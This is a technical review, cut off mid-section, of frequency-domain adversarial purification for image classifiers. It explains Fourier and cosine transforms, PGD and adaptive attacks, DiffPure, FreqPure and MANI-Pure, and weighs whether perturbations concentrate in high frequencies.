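# Adversarial purification in the frequency domain: is removing high-frequency noise enough?

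## Background: image frequencies, adversarial attacks and purification

Adversarial purification defends machine-learning models, mostly image classifiers, against inputs that someone has altered to cause a mistake. The alteration, called an adversarial perturbation, is usually too faint for a person to notice, but it makes the classifier mislabel a picture it would otherwise label correctly. A purifier processes every picture before it reaches the classifier. It is meant to remove any perturbation while leaving enough of the picture for the classifier to recognise.

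The purifier receives only the altered picture, so its designers have to guess which part of the picture is the perturbation. Many assume that it is mainly in the fine detail, so their purifiers clean or regenerate that detail and keep the broad shapes. The mathematics of waves gives "fine detail" and "broad shapes" precise meanings.

### An image as a sum of waves

A computer can represent a greyscale photograph as a grid of brightness values, and a colour photograph as three such grids. It can also represent the same information as a sum of striped patterns, or waves, each with its own direction, spacing and strength. The spatial frequency of a wave is the number of times it repeats across the image.

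The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) computes how much of each wave an image contains. For an image x of N × N pixels, in the convention that Esteves and Makadia use in *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules* (2026), it gives one coefficient for each pair of whole numbers u and v:

X(u, v) = (1/N) Σ x(m, n) · exp(−2πi(um + vn)/N), with the sum running over all pixels (m, n).

The numbers u and v count how often the wave repeats along the two sides of the picture. Each coefficient is a complex number with an amplitude and a phase. The amplitude is the strength of the wave, and its square is the power. The phase is the wave's position, which determines where the bright stripes fall. Sliding a picture sideways, so that whatever leaves at one edge comes back at the other, changes the phases but not the amplitudes. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification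 from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, accordingly treat the phase as carrying shape and structure. An inverse transform recovers the picture exactly, so a defence can edit some of the waves and turn the result back into pixels.

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) does a similar job with cosines alone. Its coefficients are ordinary positive or negative numbers with no separate phase. For a row of N pixel values, coefficient k is

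g[k] = λₖ Σ xₙ · cos((2n + 1)kπ / 2N), where λ₀ = √(1/N) and every other λₖ = √(2/N).

In a row of eight pixels, frequency k = 0 measures the average brightness, k = 1 a gradual change from light to dark, and k = 7 a pattern that changes sign at every pixel. An 8 × 8 block has 64 such patterns. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, number them from coarse to fine and treat 0 to 32 as low and 33 to 63 as high. Pei and colleagues instead separate low from high at a chosen distance from the zero frequency in the Fourier plane. The field has no agreed boundary, so two papers that refer to "low frequencies" may mean rather different components of the image.

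Neither transform directly records where in the picture a detail lies, but the wavelet transform keeps some of that information. Its simplest version uses the Haar wavelet, as does *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026). This version divides the picture into 2 × 2 blocks of pixels. Half the sum of each block's four values goes into a subband named LL (low-low), which is a half-size, smoothed copy of the picture. Differences between the same four pixels, taken across, down and diagonally, fill the subbands LH, HL and HH. Applying the procedure again to LL separates coarser detail. LL holds most of the picture's structure, as *Where is the Watermark?* (2025) explains for the related problem of hiding marks in images, and careless edits to it leave visible artefacts. The other three subbands hold edges and fine detail, which JPEG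 compression easily disturbs.

The lowest frequencies of a photograph contain its broad areas of light and dark, and on their own they look like a blur. The middle frequencies add outlines and coarse texture. The highest frequencies, viewed alone, look almost uniformly grey, with thin traces along the sharpest edges. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) splits pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, into frequency bands. The highest bands are imperceptible to people, but deep networks trained only on those bands still classify the pictures with non-trivial accuracy.

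Most of the power of a natural image lies at low frequencies. Averaged over all directions, the power at frequency f falls roughly as 1/f². *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (Randono, 2025) traces this observation to 1987 and reports one explanation, that photographs are collages of separate objects whose sizes also follow a power law.

The exponent varies between datasets. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) gives a value close to 2 for a well-known collection of natural photographs, but Mao and Li (2026), in *Flicker-DDPM*, measured 2.70 on the CIFAR-10 training images, and Randono's fit to STL10, another common dataset, is about 3. The finest wave along one side of a CIFAR-10 picture repeats 16 times. Its power is 1/256 that of the wave that repeats once if the exponent is 2, and about 1/1,800 if the exponent is 2.7. A faint perturbation can therefore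 be negligible compared with a picture's low-frequency content but still be similar in power to its high-frequency content.

### How an attacker finds a perturbation

Finding a perturbation is an optimisation problem, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put in the form that most later work uses. Training a classifier means choosing its weights θ so as to lower a loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct label y. The attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the picture, looking for the perturbation δ that solves

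maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The perturbation budget ε keeps the change small. What "small" means depends on the norm, the measure of size inside the double bars.

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single pixel value. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the attacker can raise or lower every value by up to 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale, about 3% of the range. A budget of 4/255 is common on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes.

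The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Limiting it restricts the overall size of the perturbation but lets the attacker choose how to distribute the changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, an attacker can change every value by about 2.3/255, or change a single value by half the brightness range.

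Neither norm refers to frequency. The Fourier and cosine transforms, scaled as above, preserve ℓ2 length, so an ℓ2 limit allows the same change in amplitude at low frequencies as at high ones. If perturbations do concentrate in fine detail, the cause must be the models, the data or the attack methods, not the definition of the problem.

The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Under an ℓ∞ bound it runs as follows:

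1. Start from the original picture x, or from a random point within the allowed distance of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For each pixel value, this shows whether an increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keep all values within the legal brightness range. Return to step 2.

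In symbols, with Π for the correction in step 4, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sgn(∇L(θ, xₜ, y))).

The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original image. Under an ℓ2 bound, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and scales the perturbation back to length ε whenever it grows longer.

Keeping only the signs also changes the frequency content. A smooth wave reduced to its signs becomes a square wave, whose sharp edges contain high frequencies. Maiya and colleagues note that the ℓ∞ step therefore moves some low-frequency content into high frequencies, even when they restrict the attack to low frequencies. Their ℓ2 step stays within the chosen band.

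Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This was good evidence for their models, but on others PGD can fail if its step size or loss is badly chosen, which makes a model look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to reduce that risk. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size, a third gradient-based attack, and a fourth that needs only the model's outputs. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers, and in all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy (the share of correct answers on attacked inputs) than the original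 papers had reported.

Defences such as purifiers call for an adaptive attack, one that takes account of the defence and targets it together with the classifier. Two techniques recur in such attacks:

- **Expectation over transformation (EOT)** deals with randomness. If a defence treats the same picture differently each time, a single gradient is unreliable, so the attacker averages the gradients from many runs. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the method to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints.
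- **Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA)** deals with defences that are hard to differentiate. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a simple function when computing the gradient. For a purifier this is usually the identity function, because a purifier's output resembles its input.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced BPDA and used it alongside EOT to attack nine defences from a single conference, breaking six completely and a seventh partially. Since then, robustness figures have been hard to interpret without knowing which attack produced them.

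### Adversarial training and purification

The main alternative to purification is adversarial training, which changes the classifier. During training, the developer attacks the current model, adds the resulting perturbations to the training pictures and updates the weights so that the model classifies the altered pictures correctly. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as choosing θ to minimise the average, over the training data, of the highest loss that any permitted δ can cause. PGD approximately solves the inner problem of finding the δ that causes the highest loss for each picture.

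Adversarial training protects a classifier well against the kind of attack used in training, but much less well against others. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) cite a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on ℓ∞ perturbations, which kept 49.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack, 19.2% under an ℓ2 attack and 4.8% under an attack that moves pixels instead of changing their brightness. Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation and must be repeated for each new classifier.

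A purifier does not change the classifier. Its developer trains a generative model on clean images to capture what natural images look like, without reference to any particular attack or classifier. The same purifier can therefore protect several classifiers and may work against attacks that nobody anticipated. However, the defender cannot tell which inputs have been perturbed and must purify them all, so any damage the purifier does also affects clean images.

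Early purifiers defended poorly against attacks. PixelDefend, a 2018 purifier that used a model generating images pixel by pixel, kept only 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Athalye and colleagues attacked it. Interest in purification revived with a better kind of generative model.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model learns to generate pictures by learning to remove noise. In 2022, Nie and colleagues used one to build a purifier called DiffPure. It adds random noise to the image to mask the perturbation, then uses the model to remove both.

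The first half is the forward process. Time t runs from 0, the untouched picture, to 1, practically pure noise. DiffPure goes only as far as a stopping time t*, and a single formula gives the noisy picture at that point:

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x′ + √(1 − α(t*)) · z.

Here x′ is the input image, which may have been attacked, and z is Gaussian noise drawn independently for each pixel value. The factor α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s)ds) starts at 1 and shrinks as t grows, where β is the rate at which noise is added. In the usual schedule, β rises from 0.1 to 20. At t* = 0.1, the value Nie and colleagues used for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, α is about 0.90. The image keeps roughly 95% of its contrast, and the typical noise at each pixel value is about five times the largest change allowed by an attack budget of 8/255.

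The second half, the reverse process, goes back from t* to 0 in many small steps, each of the form

dx = −½β(t)[x + 2s(x, t)]dt + √β(t) dw.

The score s is a neural network's estimate of how to change the noisy picture to make it more probable among noisy versions of natural pictures. Because dt is negative here, the first term restores contrast and pushes the picture along the score. The second term, dw, adds a little fresh noise. At t = 0 the result goes to the classifier. Two runs on the same input give slightly different pictures, and this randomness matters for robustness. When Nie and colleagues replaced the reverse process with a deterministic equivalent, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.64% to 39.86%.

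Choosing t* involves a trade-off that recurs throughout the subject. Nie and colleagues prove that the forward process brings the distribution of attacked pictures steadily closer to that of clean ones, which favours a large t*. They also prove a bound on the distance between the purified picture and the clean original. It has three terms: the size of the perturbation, a term for the random noise, and a term for the correction by the score. The last two grow with t*, so the bound is smallest at t* = 0, where there is no purification and only the perturbation remains. But even a small perturbation can cause a misclassification when an attacker has chosen its direction, so some noise is worth the damage it does. Too much noise destroys the content that identifies the object, and the reverse process may then produce a convincing picture of something else. Nie and colleagues used small values,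 such as 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for ImageNet.

The noise has the same power at every frequency, while the picture's power falls steeply at higher frequencies, so the noise obscures fine detail first, as *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) describes. Choosing t* is therefore loosely like choosing a cut-off frequency.

DiffPure's robust accuracy of 70.64% under AutoAttack was well above that of the best adversarially trained models of the same design without extra training data, but later work indicates that this figure was too high. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in how earlier evaluations computed gradients through diffusion purifiers. They also objected to judging a random defence by a single run. They corrected the gradients, counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications led to a wrong label,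 and reported robustness below 17.19%. DiffPure remains the template for later purifiers, many of which keep its two processes but treat particular frequencies differently.

Researchers disagree about which frequencies a purifier can safely keep. Pei and colleagues find that the damage from perturbations tends to rise with frequency, and their method carries low-frequency information from the attacked image into the purified one. Maiya and colleagues argue that perturbations depend on the dataset and are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon. If they are right, a purifier that preserves the low frequencies may preserve part of the attack, while one that corrects every band risks damaging the content the classifier needs.

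## The case for removing high frequencies and keeping low ones

The idea that attacks alter an image's fine detail predates diffusion purification. It arose because early perturbations looked like faint static, and ordinary denoising often restored the correct label. The modern version adds a reason to preserve low frequencies. On this view, they carry most of an image's power and a small perturbation barely changes them, so a purifier that alters them damages the image without any benefit.

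### Blur and JPEG compression

The simplest blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its neighbours. It is a low-pass filter, which suppresses high frequencies and lets low ones through. In a row of 32 pixels, averaging each pixel with its two neighbours keeps about 99% of the amplitude of a wave that completes one cycle along the row, but only a third for a pattern that changes sign at every pixel. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2016) found that a 3 × 3 averaging filter undid many attacks.

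The attacks in question did not account for the filter, but Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated it with attacks that did. A blur is a convolution with fixed weights, so an attacker can treat it as an extra first layer of the classifier and compute gradients through it.

JPEG compression is more selective. An encoder splits the picture into 8 × 8 blocks, applies the DCT to each block, divides every coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are larger at high frequencies, where the eye is less sensitive. In the standard example table for brightness, the steps are 10 to 16 at the lowest frequencies and about 100 at the highest.

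JPEG was in effect an early purifier that removed only high frequencies, though it wasn't designed as one. Suppose a perturbation changes every pixel by 8 brightness levels and spreads its power evenly over the block, so that it adds about 8 to each coefficient. At the highest frequencies, where photographs have little power, JPEG's rounding usually gives zero with or without the perturbation. At the lowest frequencies, a change of 8 is often enough to change a coefficient's rounded value, so some of the perturbation remains.

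Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A Study of the Effect of JPG Compression on Adversarial Images*, found that compression often reversed much of the damage from small perturbations made with the fast gradient sign method, but was not enough for larger ones. JPEG's rounding step also stops naive gradient-based attacks, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-Resistant Adversarial Images*, got around this by attacking through a smooth approximation of the rounding. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against a defence that offered JPEG among several transformations, and reduced its accuracy to zero.

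Filtering also reduces accuracy on clean images. In *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, Bu (2023) gives an example of a 4–5% loss and attributes it to the filter permanently destroying high-frequency information.

Proponents of the high-frequency view can fairly reply that these failures don't refute it. The filters were deterministic and easy to imitate, and they deleted detail without replacing it. A generative model replaces the detail, with slight differences each time.

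### Detail that networks use and people cannot see

The early filters had little theory behind them, even when they worked. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) offered a theory in *High-Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They split CIFAR-10 pictures into low-frequency and high-frequency parts, with the cutoff at a distance of 12 from the zero frequency in the Fourier plane, and gave each part to a trained network separately. For some pictures, the network correctly labelled the high-frequency part, in which a person sees almost nothing, but mislabelled the low-frequency part, which looks to a person much like the original.

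Their explanation is that people label pictures mostly by their low frequencies, but within any one dataset, some high-frequency patterns also correlate with particular labels. Training adjusts a network only to lower its loss, which doesn't favor patterns that people can see. Using both kinds of pattern raises accuracy on test pictures from the same dataset, but it also makes the network's output depend on content that an attacker can alter without anyone noticing. On this account, the same high-frequency patterns contribute to both a network's accuracy and its vulnerability, which would explain why more robust networks tend to be less accurate on clean pictures.

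Wang and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks learn smoother filters in their first layer, which respond less to high frequencies. Smoothing the filters of an ordinary network after training made it only slightly more robust, so sensitivity to high frequencies probably explained only part of the vulnerability in their experiments.

The observation that networks can classify images from high-frequency detail that people cannot see has held up well. Later experiments found the same ability in networks trained only on the highest bands of CIFAR-10. Bu likewise describes adversarially trained models as relying mainly on low-frequency information. The explanation of adversarial examples is disputed, since Maiya and colleagues reject the claim that perturbations are a high-frequency phenomenon at all. It is also incomplete, because attackers can exploit a classifier's use of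 high frequencies, but only measurements of real perturbations can show whether they mostly do.

### FreqPure: what the attack changes and what the noise changes

Pei and colleagues made such measurements and used them to design a purifier, FreqPure, which they presented as a spotlight poster at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025. Their work is the most developed version of the high-frequency view.

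Pei and colleagues start from a dilemma, described in their conference slides. A diffusion purifier that adds a lot of noise and has no guidance in the reverse process loses the content of the picture. But steering the reverse process towards the input can bring the perturbation back, because the input is the attacked picture. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) used the whole attacked picture as the guide. In Pei and colleagues' comparison for BPDA with EOT on CIFAR-10, that method kept 75.59% accuracy, against 81.45% for the unguided DiffPure. This is consistent with the guidance bringing back some of the perturbation, though the two methods differ in other ways as well. FreqPure uses as its guide only the part of the input that the attack has hardly changed.

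To find that part, they attacked 512 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures with PGD and AutoAttack, under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits of several sizes. The targets were four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG19, DenseNet and ConvNeXt) and a vision transformer, a design that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. With X for the transform of the clean picture, X′ for that of the attacked one, and φ and φ′ for their phases, they measured two kinds of damage at each frequency:

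amplitude damage = average of | |X′(u, v)| − |X(u, v)| | / |X(u, v)|

phase damage = average of |φ′(u, v) − φ(u, v)|.

Both measures rose almost steadily with frequency, for the transformer as well as the convolutional networks. The change in amplitude was expressed as a percentage because amplitudes in natural images fall steeply with frequency, but this also makes an equal absolute change look larger at high frequencies.

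The other half of the argument concerns the noise that a diffusion purifier adds. The Fourier transform is linear, so the formula for the noisy picture carries over to each coefficient separately:

Xₜ(u, v) = √α(t) · X(u, v) + √(1 − α(t)) · Z(u, v).

Z is the transform of the noise and, with the scaling used above, has an average power of 1 at every frequency. The coefficient X can be drawn as an arrow in the complex plane, with the amplitude as its length and the phase as its angle. The noise moves the arrow's tip by a random amount along each axis, which changes both the amplitude and the phase.

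Pei and colleagues' amplitude theorem gives the variance of the change in length. A length of this kind follows the Rice distribution. When the arrow is much longer than the typical displacement of its tip, its average length is approximately √α|X| + (1 − α)/(4√α|X|). The average of its squared length is exactly α|X|² + (1 − α). Subtracting the square of the average length from that leaves

Var(ΔA) ≈ (1 − α)/2 − (1 − α)² / (16α|X|²).

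The paper's main text has |X| where this formula has |X|². The appendix restates the theorem with the square, as a "Modified Edition", and the derivation confirms that the square is correct. The error does not affect the argument, because the last term is tiny for a strong wave with or without the square.

The phase theorem takes the ratio of signal to noise, SNR = √α|X| / (√(1 − α)|Z|), and gives, to a first-order approximation,

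Var(Δθ) ≈ 1/√(1 − 1/SNR²) − 1.

The typical phase error is about 4 degrees when the signal is ten times as strong as the noise, and about 23 degrees when it is only twice as strong. Both variances grow with t, so adding more noise disturbs every frequency further.

These results assume a high signal-to-noise ratio. The phase formula goes to infinity as the ratio falls to 1, although no phase can be wrong by more than half a turn. The amplitude formula gives a negative variance once √α|X| is less than about 0.35 times √(1 − α). Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, so the assumption is safest there, where the argument depends on it. It often fails at high frequencies, which FreqPure does not try to keep.

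The objection is that the noise damages low frequencies unnecessarily. The theorems don't imply that it damages them most, since the main term of the amplitude variance is the same at every frequency and the phase error is smallest where the picture is strongest. At DiffPure's setting for CIFAR-10, the noise is about five times the size of a perturbation that uses its full ℓ∞ budget at every pixel. If that perturbation spreads evenly over the frequencies, the same ratio holds for each coefficient, and the defender's noise changes the broad shapes far more than the attacker did. I think this is the strongest form of the argument, because it holds even if the perturbation doesn't favour high frequencies, as long as it isn't concentrated in low ones.

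Both theorems describe the noisy picture before the diffusion model repairs it, so they don't prove on their own that the purified picture is worse. As evidence for that, Pei and colleagues cite DiffPure's results on ImageNet. Raising t* from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered clean accuracy from 73.96% to 72.85% and raised robust accuracy from 40.63% to 48.24%. At 0.4, both fell, to 61.71% and 41.67%. Beyond some point, extra noise therefore destroys more content than perturbation, but these figures don't show which frequencies are affected.

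### How FreqPure works

FreqPure begins as DiffPure does, by adding noise to the input x′ up to a stopping time t*. It then repeats the following at each step of the reverse process:

1. The diffusion network predicts the noise ẑ in the current picture x(t). Removing it gives an estimate of the clean picture, x̂ = (x(t) − √(1 − α(t)) · ẑ) / √α(t).
2. A Fourier transform splits each colour channel of x̂, and of the attacked input x′, into amplitudes and phases.
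3. In the amplitude exchange, the amplitudes of x′ replace those of x̂ at every frequency closer than D_A to the zero frequency.
4. In the phase projection, FreqPure compares the phases of x̂ and x′ at every frequency closer than D_P. Where they differ by more than δ, it moves the phase of x̂ to the nearest value within δ of the input's.
5. An inverse transform turns the result into a corrected estimate. The sampler then draws the next, slightly less noisy picture from a Gaussian distribution centred on a weighted mix of the corrected estimate and the current picture.

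The diffusion model generates everything outside the two circles. Because FreqPure applies the correction at every step, the model keeps regenerating the detail around the preserved shapes, so the detail and shapes should fit together better than if FreqPure inserted the low frequencies into a finished image.

Pei and colleagues treat phase more cautiously than amplitude because they regard low-frequency amplitudes as almost unaffected by attacks but find that attacks disturb phase at every frequency. Copying the low-frequency phases outright would, in their words, "preserve the adversarial perturbations", so the tolerance δ lets the diffusion model move each phase some way towards what is natural for such a picture. Even the leading high-frequency-only method therefore does not treat the low band as perfectly clean.

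### How little it keeps

The best settings Pei and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 were D_A = 3, D_P = 2 and δ = 0.2, which is about 11 degrees if δ is in radians. A 32 × 32 colour channel has 1,024 Fourier coefficients, of which 25 lie closer than 3 to the zero frequency and 9 lie closer than 2. FreqPure therefore copies the amplitudes of 2.4% of the coefficients and restricts the phases of 0.9%.

Even those counts overstate the amount of information, because the coefficients of a real-valued image come in mirrored pairs with equal amplitudes and opposite phases. The 25 amplitudes therefore contain only 13 separate numbers. One of the 9 phases belongs to the average brightness, and the other eight contain only four separate numbers.

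The preserved waves repeat at most twice along either side of the picture, so "keeping the low frequencies" here means keeping a very rough blur. A person could perhaps make out a dark object on a light background, but not tell a cat from a dog. The diffusion model regenerates the outlines and coarse textures as well as the finest detail, and so it also regenerates most of what other work calls middle frequencies.

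These few coefficients account for roughly 70% of the image's power, excluding average brightness, given the exponent of 2.70 that Mao and Li measured on CIFAR-10. This helps explain how constraining so few of them can keep the reverse process close to the original.

The small radii also mean that FreqPure's success is evidence only that the adversarial perturbation left in about two dozen coefficients per channel does tolerably little harm under the attacks Pei and colleagues ran. It doesn't show that a purifier could safely keep everything below, say, the middle of the spectrum. Larger radii would have preserved more of the image, so if they had been just as safe, they would probably have performed better.

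### Results

Pei and colleagues tested on a fixed random subset of 512 images and averaged the results over three runs. On CIFAR-10, PGD ran for 200 steps and AutoAttack and BPDA for 100, with 20 purifications per gradient estimate. The ImageNet attacks ran for 20 steps. To obtain gradients, the attacker used a surrogate process from Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023). This process removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps, so there is enough memory to differentiate through it. Pei and colleagues concede that accurate gradients remain hard to compute.

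The classifiers were two sizes of WideResNet, a convolutional design common in this field, and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. All figures are percentages.

| Test | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, robust | FreqPure, clean | FreqPure, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 90.07 | 56.84 | 92.19 | 59.39 |
| Same, AutoAttack | 90.07 | 63.60 | 92.19 | 77.35 |
| Same, BPDA with EOT | 90.07 | 81.45 | 92.19 | 89.07 |
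| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, PGD, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.41 | 79.45 | 92.19 | 87.89 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 90.43 | 51.13 | 92.52 | 62.50 |
| Same, AutoAttack | 90.43 | 66.06 | 92.52 | 78.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, PGD, ℓ∞ 4/255 (DiffPure at t* = 0.3) | 72.85 | 48.24 | 71.88 | 59.77 |

FreqPure beats DiffPure on robust accuracy in every row, and on CIFAR-10 it also damages clean pictures less. Its purified pictures are also closer to the originals. Pei and colleagues measured this using DINO, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. For attacked pictures, the similarity to the clean original was 0.877 after FreqPure and 0.820 after DiffPure, where 1 is a perfect match.

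FreqPure's lead over other recent purifiers is much smaller. *Diffusion Models Demand Contrastive Guidance for Adversarial Purification to Advance* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) steers the reverse process without using frequency bands. Under AutoAttack, its method scored 77.08% with the smaller WideResNet, 0.27 points behind FreqPure, and 79.10% with the larger one, about a point ahead. On 512 pictures, 0.27 points is one or two pictures, and each score has a sampling error of around 2 points. Under PGD, FreqPure led by about ten points, even though the attack on Bai and colleagues' method ran for half as many steps.

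Accuracy also varies widely by attack, with the same purifier and classifier keeping 89.07% under BPDA but 59.39% under PGD. A real attacker can pick the method that works best, so the lowest figure is the one to quote. By that standard, adversarial training did better on CIFAR-10, where the best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 in the comparison kept 66.01% under PGD and the best WideResNet-70-16 kept 69.97%. On ImageNet, FreqPure did better, with 59.77% against 39.11% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50.

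These figures come from the current preprint, which opens with a notice that the experimental results "Have Been Updated". Pei and colleagues posted three versions between 2 May and 11 June 2025. In both the preprint and conference abstracts, they claim that the method significantly outperforms most current defences, but they give no numbers in either.

The preprint's discussion of ImageNet seems to contain a remnant of older results. It first reports that FreqPure beats its competitors by 0.53 points in clean accuracy and 3.52 in robust accuracy. A few sentences later, it reports a loss of 2.1 points in clean accuracy and a gain of 3.23 in robust accuracy. Only the later statement matches the results table. The update apparently turned a small advantage in clean accuracy into a small disadvantage, which weakens the claim that keeping low frequencies protects content on ImageNet, but it barely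 changed the gain in robust accuracy.

### MANI-Pure: changing the noise as well

FreqPure keeps the usual forward process, which adds equal noise at every frequency, and repairs the low frequencies afterwards. *MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, September 2025) proposed avoiding some of the damage by adding less noise at frequencies where the image signal is strong and more where it is weak. Its measurements again showed perturbations concentrated at high frequencies, with patterns that varied between attacks.

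MANI stands for magnitude-adaptive noise injection, magnitude being another word for amplitude. The method divides the attacked picture's spectrum into n bands and computes the average amplitude Mᵢ in each. It then gives each band the weight

wᵢ = 1 / (Mᵢ^γ + ε₀),

where ε₀ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The exponent γ controls how sharply the weights differ. At γ = 1.8, a band with a tenth of the amplitude of another gets about 63 times its weight. Huang and colleagues found that eight bands worked best, with γ between 1.6 and 1.8. An inverse Fourier transform turns the weights into a map W with one value per pixel, and the method multiplies ordinary Gaussian noise by that map, pixel by pixel, before adding it to the picture. The reverse process is FreqPure's, with its amplitude exchange and phase projection.

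The multiplication by a pixel map does not do what the description promises. If the noise at each pixel is independent of the noise at every other, its expected power at frequency (u, v) is

(1/N²) Σ W(m, n)²,

which contains neither u nor v. However much the noise varies from place to place, on average it has equal power at all frequencies. To put more noise into chosen bands, one would have to multiply the noise's Fourier coefficients by the weights and then transform back. Taken as written, the equations vary the noise by position and not by band. Huang and colleagues do report that their noise resembles real perturbations more closely than uniform noise does, with a KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) of 0.16 against 0.50. That may be so, but it does not show that the noise targets high frequencies.

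On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, MANI-Pure scored 92.57% on clean images, 61.32% under PGD and 78.69% under AutoAttack. It beat FreqPure by about 0.4 points on clean images and by between one and two points under each attack. The PGD comparison may not be fair, because Huang and colleagues state that they followed their usual settings, which run PGD for ten steps, while the FreqPure figures they list are identical to those Pei and colleagues obtained with 200 steps. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, MANI-Pure scored slightly higher than FreqPure under PGD but lower under AutoAttack, at 61.79% against FreqPure's 63.49%.

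In their main experiments, they defend CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by matching it to written labels. With the larger version of CLIP on CIFAR-10, MANI-Pure's accuracy was 94.14% on clean pictures, close to the undefended model's 94.73%, and 91.02% under a ten-step PGD attack. Ten steps is a light attack on a randomised defence, though Huang and colleagues defend the choice with a test in which more steps barely lowered the defended models' accuracy. Still, DiffPure scored 85.55% in this setting, compared with 56.84% in Pei and colleagues' table. The classifiers differ, but a gap that large is a reason not to read the CLIP figures as measurements against a determined attacker.

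The more useful result for the high-frequency view comes from testing the two components separately and together in the same CLIP setting. The adaptive noise alone added 0.78 points to both clean and robust accuracy. FreqPure's step alone added 5.25 points to clean accuracy and 4.62 to robust accuracy, and the two together added 7.62 and 5.47. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping the input's low frequencies, and a research group other than FreqPure's measured it. The structural similarity of the purified pictures followed the same pattern. On SSIM, which equals 1 for identical pictures, DiffPure scored 0.834, FreqPure 0.917 and the combination 0.927.

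## The case that adversarial perturbations belong to no single frequency band

A gradient-based attacker changes whatever the classifier responds to most, which depends on the classifier's training images, architecture and training method. On this view, a purifier that always keeps the low frequencies protects only classifiers that are vulnerable at other frequencies.

Maiya and colleagues made the main case for this view in 2021, a year before DiffPure. They reached the same conclusion in the conference version, *Unifying the Harmonic Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023). Most of their experiments used ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, so their results are now dated. Later work has extended them and in places contradicted them.

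### A generalisation from CIFAR-10

Maiya and colleagues trace the high-frequency view to a *post hoc* fallacy. Researchers assumed that perturbations people cannot see must be fine detail, and took the early success of blurring and JPEG compression as confirmation. Maiya and colleagues object to that evidence on two grounds.

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, and the same defences reportedly look doubtful on ImageNet and on TinyImageNet, a version with smaller pictures and fewer classes. This is somewhat overstated, because one of the papers cited for the larger datasets is the JPEG study by Dziugaite and colleagues, in which compression often worked against small perturbations.

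The other, more serious complaint is that the method can only find attacks in high frequencies, which makes it poor evidence about where attacks lie. An experimenter can remove the high frequencies from an attacked picture and see whether the right label comes back. Removing the low frequencies is not a useful test, because they carry much of what identifies the object, so accuracy falls whether or not they contain any of the attack. The method also did not explain why Sharma and colleagues had succeeded in 2019 with attacks confined to low frequencies.

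### Which frequencies change the output

Maiya and colleagues replaced the blocking test with two measurements that treat all frequencies alike. The first uses the gradient ∂y/∂δ, where y is the classifier's highest output score and δ is the perturbation. This gradient shows how a small change at each pixel affects y, and its cosine transform, D(∂y/∂δ), shows how a small change at each frequency affects y. They averaged this transform over each dataset's validation images while attacking the model with PGD.

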